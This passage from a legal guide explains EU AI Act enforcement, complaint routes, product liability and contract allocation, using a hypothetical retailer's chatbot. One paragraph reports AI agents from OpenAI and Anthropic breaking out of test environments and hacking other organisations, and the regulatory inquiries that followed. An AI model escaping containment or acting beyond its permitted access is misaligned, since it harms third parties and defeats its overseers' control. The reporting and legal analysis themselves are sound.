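The company can try to end the case early by offering commitments under Article 75b. For example, the provider of an image chatbot might offer to check every finished picture for nudity and to fix reported gaps within two days. If the AI Office considers these commitments sufficient, it can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if the facts change materially, or if the company gave it false or incomplete information. This puts safeguards in place sooner than a long dispute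 would, but it may leave open whether the company broke the law.

The AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments on a company that ignores its decisions, refuses an inspection or breaks a binding commitment. The limit is 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The sentence in Article 75c is badly worded and could almost mean 5% of *annual* turnover per day, but that would ruin a company within weeks. On the sensible reading, the limit for a company with 200 million euros in turnover is

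5% × €200 million ÷ 365 ≈ €27,400 a day

These provisions apply only to companies that the AI Office supervises. The authority that supervises the retailer has general powers under EU product-safety law, which include ordering a company to correct or withdraw a product. Any daily penalties would depend on national law.

### What has happened since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over models on 2 August 2026. It still prefers to start with what the European Commission calls a technical compliance dialogue, in which officials and developers discuss how the developer meets its duties. It reserves its formal powers for cases that dialogue doesn't resolve.

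On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, found them less simple than the title suggested. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

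Some questions concerned copyright, including the public summary of training content. Developers of models with systemic risk got further questions about their additional duties. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays an interview with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model;
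- what access they give to outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' advice;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The answers to the last two could eventually help companies like the retailer, which can do little to check a developer's safeguards. But the Commission hasn't announced that it will publish those answers.

The most serious inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission questioned both companies in October. By late November it had asked for more information, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open in December or January.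 At that point the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

It is doubtful whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same question. The Act exempts research and most testing before release. But a developer of a model with systemic risk must assess the risks and keep the model secure, and the exemption is a weak defence if a model was already on the market when it escaped.

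None of these inquiries is about a clothes shop's chatbot, and by early December no authority appeared to have announced a case under the Act against the provider or deployer of an ordinary AI system.

One reason may be a lack of staff. The AI Office unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission appears to be hiring, judging by the headline of Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The amendment requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, but sets no number and leaves the matter to the EU's budget procedure. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report). In an open letter that Uuk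 summarises, campaigners and researchers argued that the EU needs people who can check what developers declare about themselves, because the strictest duties depend largely on those declarations.

The national authority that supervises the retailer may barely exist yet. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). By 17 June, nine states had designated both of the required types of authority and 12 had bills pending, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). Once designated, an authority also needs staff who understand the subject. The Commission can take a state that has designated no authority to court, but a formal infringement procedure takes time.

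A retailer would be taking a risk if it ignored the Act because its country has been slow to set up an enforcement authority. The duties apply whether or not anybody is checking, and a new authority could still investigate a system that is in use when it starts work. Customers and competitors may also sue under other laws.

### Complaints

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, even if they are neither a customer nor a victim. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to an investigation or compensation.

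The AI Office has an online form for complaints about the systems it supervises. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, complainants must identify themselves, though a separate whistleblower tool lets people who work with AI companies report anonymously. The colleague who was digitally undressed with the retailer's try-on function would have to complain to the national authority instead. If she sent the form to the AI Office by mistake, the Office could forward her complaint with her consent, provided her country had an authority to receive it.

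The retailer can itself complain about the developer of its model. Article 89(2) gives downstream providers this right, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers all the duties of model developers, from documentation to the reduction of systemic risks. The retailer must explain why it counts as a downstream provider, give reasons for its complaint and, where possible, provide evidence. If the developer ignored two written requests for documentation that the Act entitles the retailer to, those requests would be good initial evidence.

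This right is useful mainly as a threat, because a shop that depends on a developer's API will be reluctant to report the developer to the European Commission and can't do so anonymously. A company that only deploys an AI system doesn't have the right, and the general complaint form excludes breaches of the model rules. So a shop that uses another company's widget has to persuade the widget's provider to complain.

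### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act gives victims no right to damages, and fines that the AI Office imposes go into the EU budget. But since the 1980s, EU law has made manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 expressly extends this to software, including software that people use over the internet. It applies through national laws to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If the retailer launched its assistant in June, the old rules still apply to that version, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software.

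The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, has it developed, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on it. Recital 13 treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, so the retailer is the manufacturer of its assistant. If the retailer bought a widget and renamed it "Clara from the shop", it would probably be the manufacturer of that too, and may take on more liability than it expects. Under the AI Act, a new name alone probably doesn't make the retailer the provider.

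The developer of the model can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. When both companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for harm caused by defects in that product.

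#### When modification makes a manufacturer

A company that substantially modifies another firm's product, outside that firm's control, and then offers it to others also counts as a manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

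The amount of compute used doesn't matter for this test. Fine-tuning a finished image tool on swimwear pictures might take only a few hours on eight chips, but it would still be a substantial modification if it made the tool much more likely to comply with requests to undress people. The retailer could escape liability for a defect in a part of the tool that its fine-tuning hadn't affected, but it would be hard to show which part of a neural network that was.

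#### Where a mere deployer stands

The directive doesn't make a company liable if it only uses an AI system. If the shop runs another firm's widget under that firm's brand, an injured customer must normally claim from the widget firm or, if that firm is outside the EU, from its importer or EU representative. But a shop that offers customers a chat widget could arguably be a distributor, and a distributor becomes liable itself if it fails to name one of these parties within a month of a request.

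The deployer can still be liable under national law for its own carelessness, for example if it kept using a tool it knew was dangerous.

#### Which harm counts

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, and discrimination or a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself, so it leaves out most of the harm a shop's AI is likely to cause.

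| What happens | Claim under the directive? | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant promises a refund and the shop refuses it | No | Contract and consumer law |
| The try-on function undresses a colleague, who develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder | Possibly | Data protection law, national law on privacy and image rights |
| The same happens, and she is distressed but not ill | No | The same |
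| The ranking tool rejects an applicant because of a career break | No | Anti-discrimination and data protection law |
| The assistant wrongly tells a customer with a latex allergy that a waistband contains no latex | Disputed | Contract law, national law on negligence |

In the second row, the retailer can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a malicious customer made the picture. If a defect in the product contributed to the harm, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim but can later try to recover money from the customer.

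The latex case is harder because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held under the old rules that a newspaper wasn't a defective product merely because it printed a health tip that injured a reader. The retailer would argue that its assistant's answer is just bad advice, like the tip. The customer would reply that there was nothing wrong with the newspaper as a newspaper, but an assistant meant to relay the catalogue doesn't work if it gets the catalogue wrong. The customer's argument seems better, but the Court hasn't ruled on it.

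#### Proof

The victim must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. That is difficult for somebody who has only a screenshot, so the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The duty to have safeguards against abusive images may well be such a requirement, so a breach of the AI Act could help the victim win even if no authority fined the retailer.

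The retailer's test records could therefore be used as evidence in court. They would help the retailer if they showed that it tested carefully and fixed problems quickly, but hurt it if they showed that it had known about a gap for months.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, including some that product liability doesn't cover, such as claims for discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states.

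This disadvantages the rejected applicant in the table, among others. They can still rely on anti-discrimination law, which eases the burden of proof somewhat, but the rules on evidence vary between countries. The colleague is better off, because data protection law provides compensation for distress as well as financial loss. She would still have to show that the retailer, and not just the customer, had broken that law.

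### Contracts and usage policies

Companies can agree by contract which of them ultimately pays a cost, but they can't transfer a duty under the AI Act. If the retailer's web agency promises to add the AI notice and forgets, the authority can still fine the retailer, which may then claim damages from the agency. A company also can't use its terms and conditions to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person under the Product Liability Directive.

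How the retailer and the developer split the compensation depends largely on their contract. Suppose a defect in the model injures a customer, a court awards the customer 60,000 euros, and the customer claims it all from the retailer. The retailer could normally recover the money from the developer. But if their contract validly limits the developer's liability to a year's fees, and the retailer paid 8,000 euros in that year, the retailer has to bear the other 52,000. A small shop is unlikely to persuade a very large developer to remove such a limit, but it can buy insurance or leave out the functions most likely to hurt somebody.

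Developers also pass duties on to customers through usage policies, the rules customers accept to use a model. A typical policy bans certain uses, such as sexual images of people who haven't consented, and may require the customer to disclose the use of AI or have a person check important decisions. The retailer can therefore have a contractual duty to filter or monitor its assistant that the AI Act does not impose.

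The developer can enforce its usage policy much faster than any authority can enforce the Act. If it sees thousands of abusive requests coming from the retailer's account, it can cut off access the same day, without issuing preliminary findings or giving the retailer a right to be heard. The retailer should read the usage policy alongside the Act and ask for a contract that gives it notice and a chance to fix the problem before the developer cuts off access.
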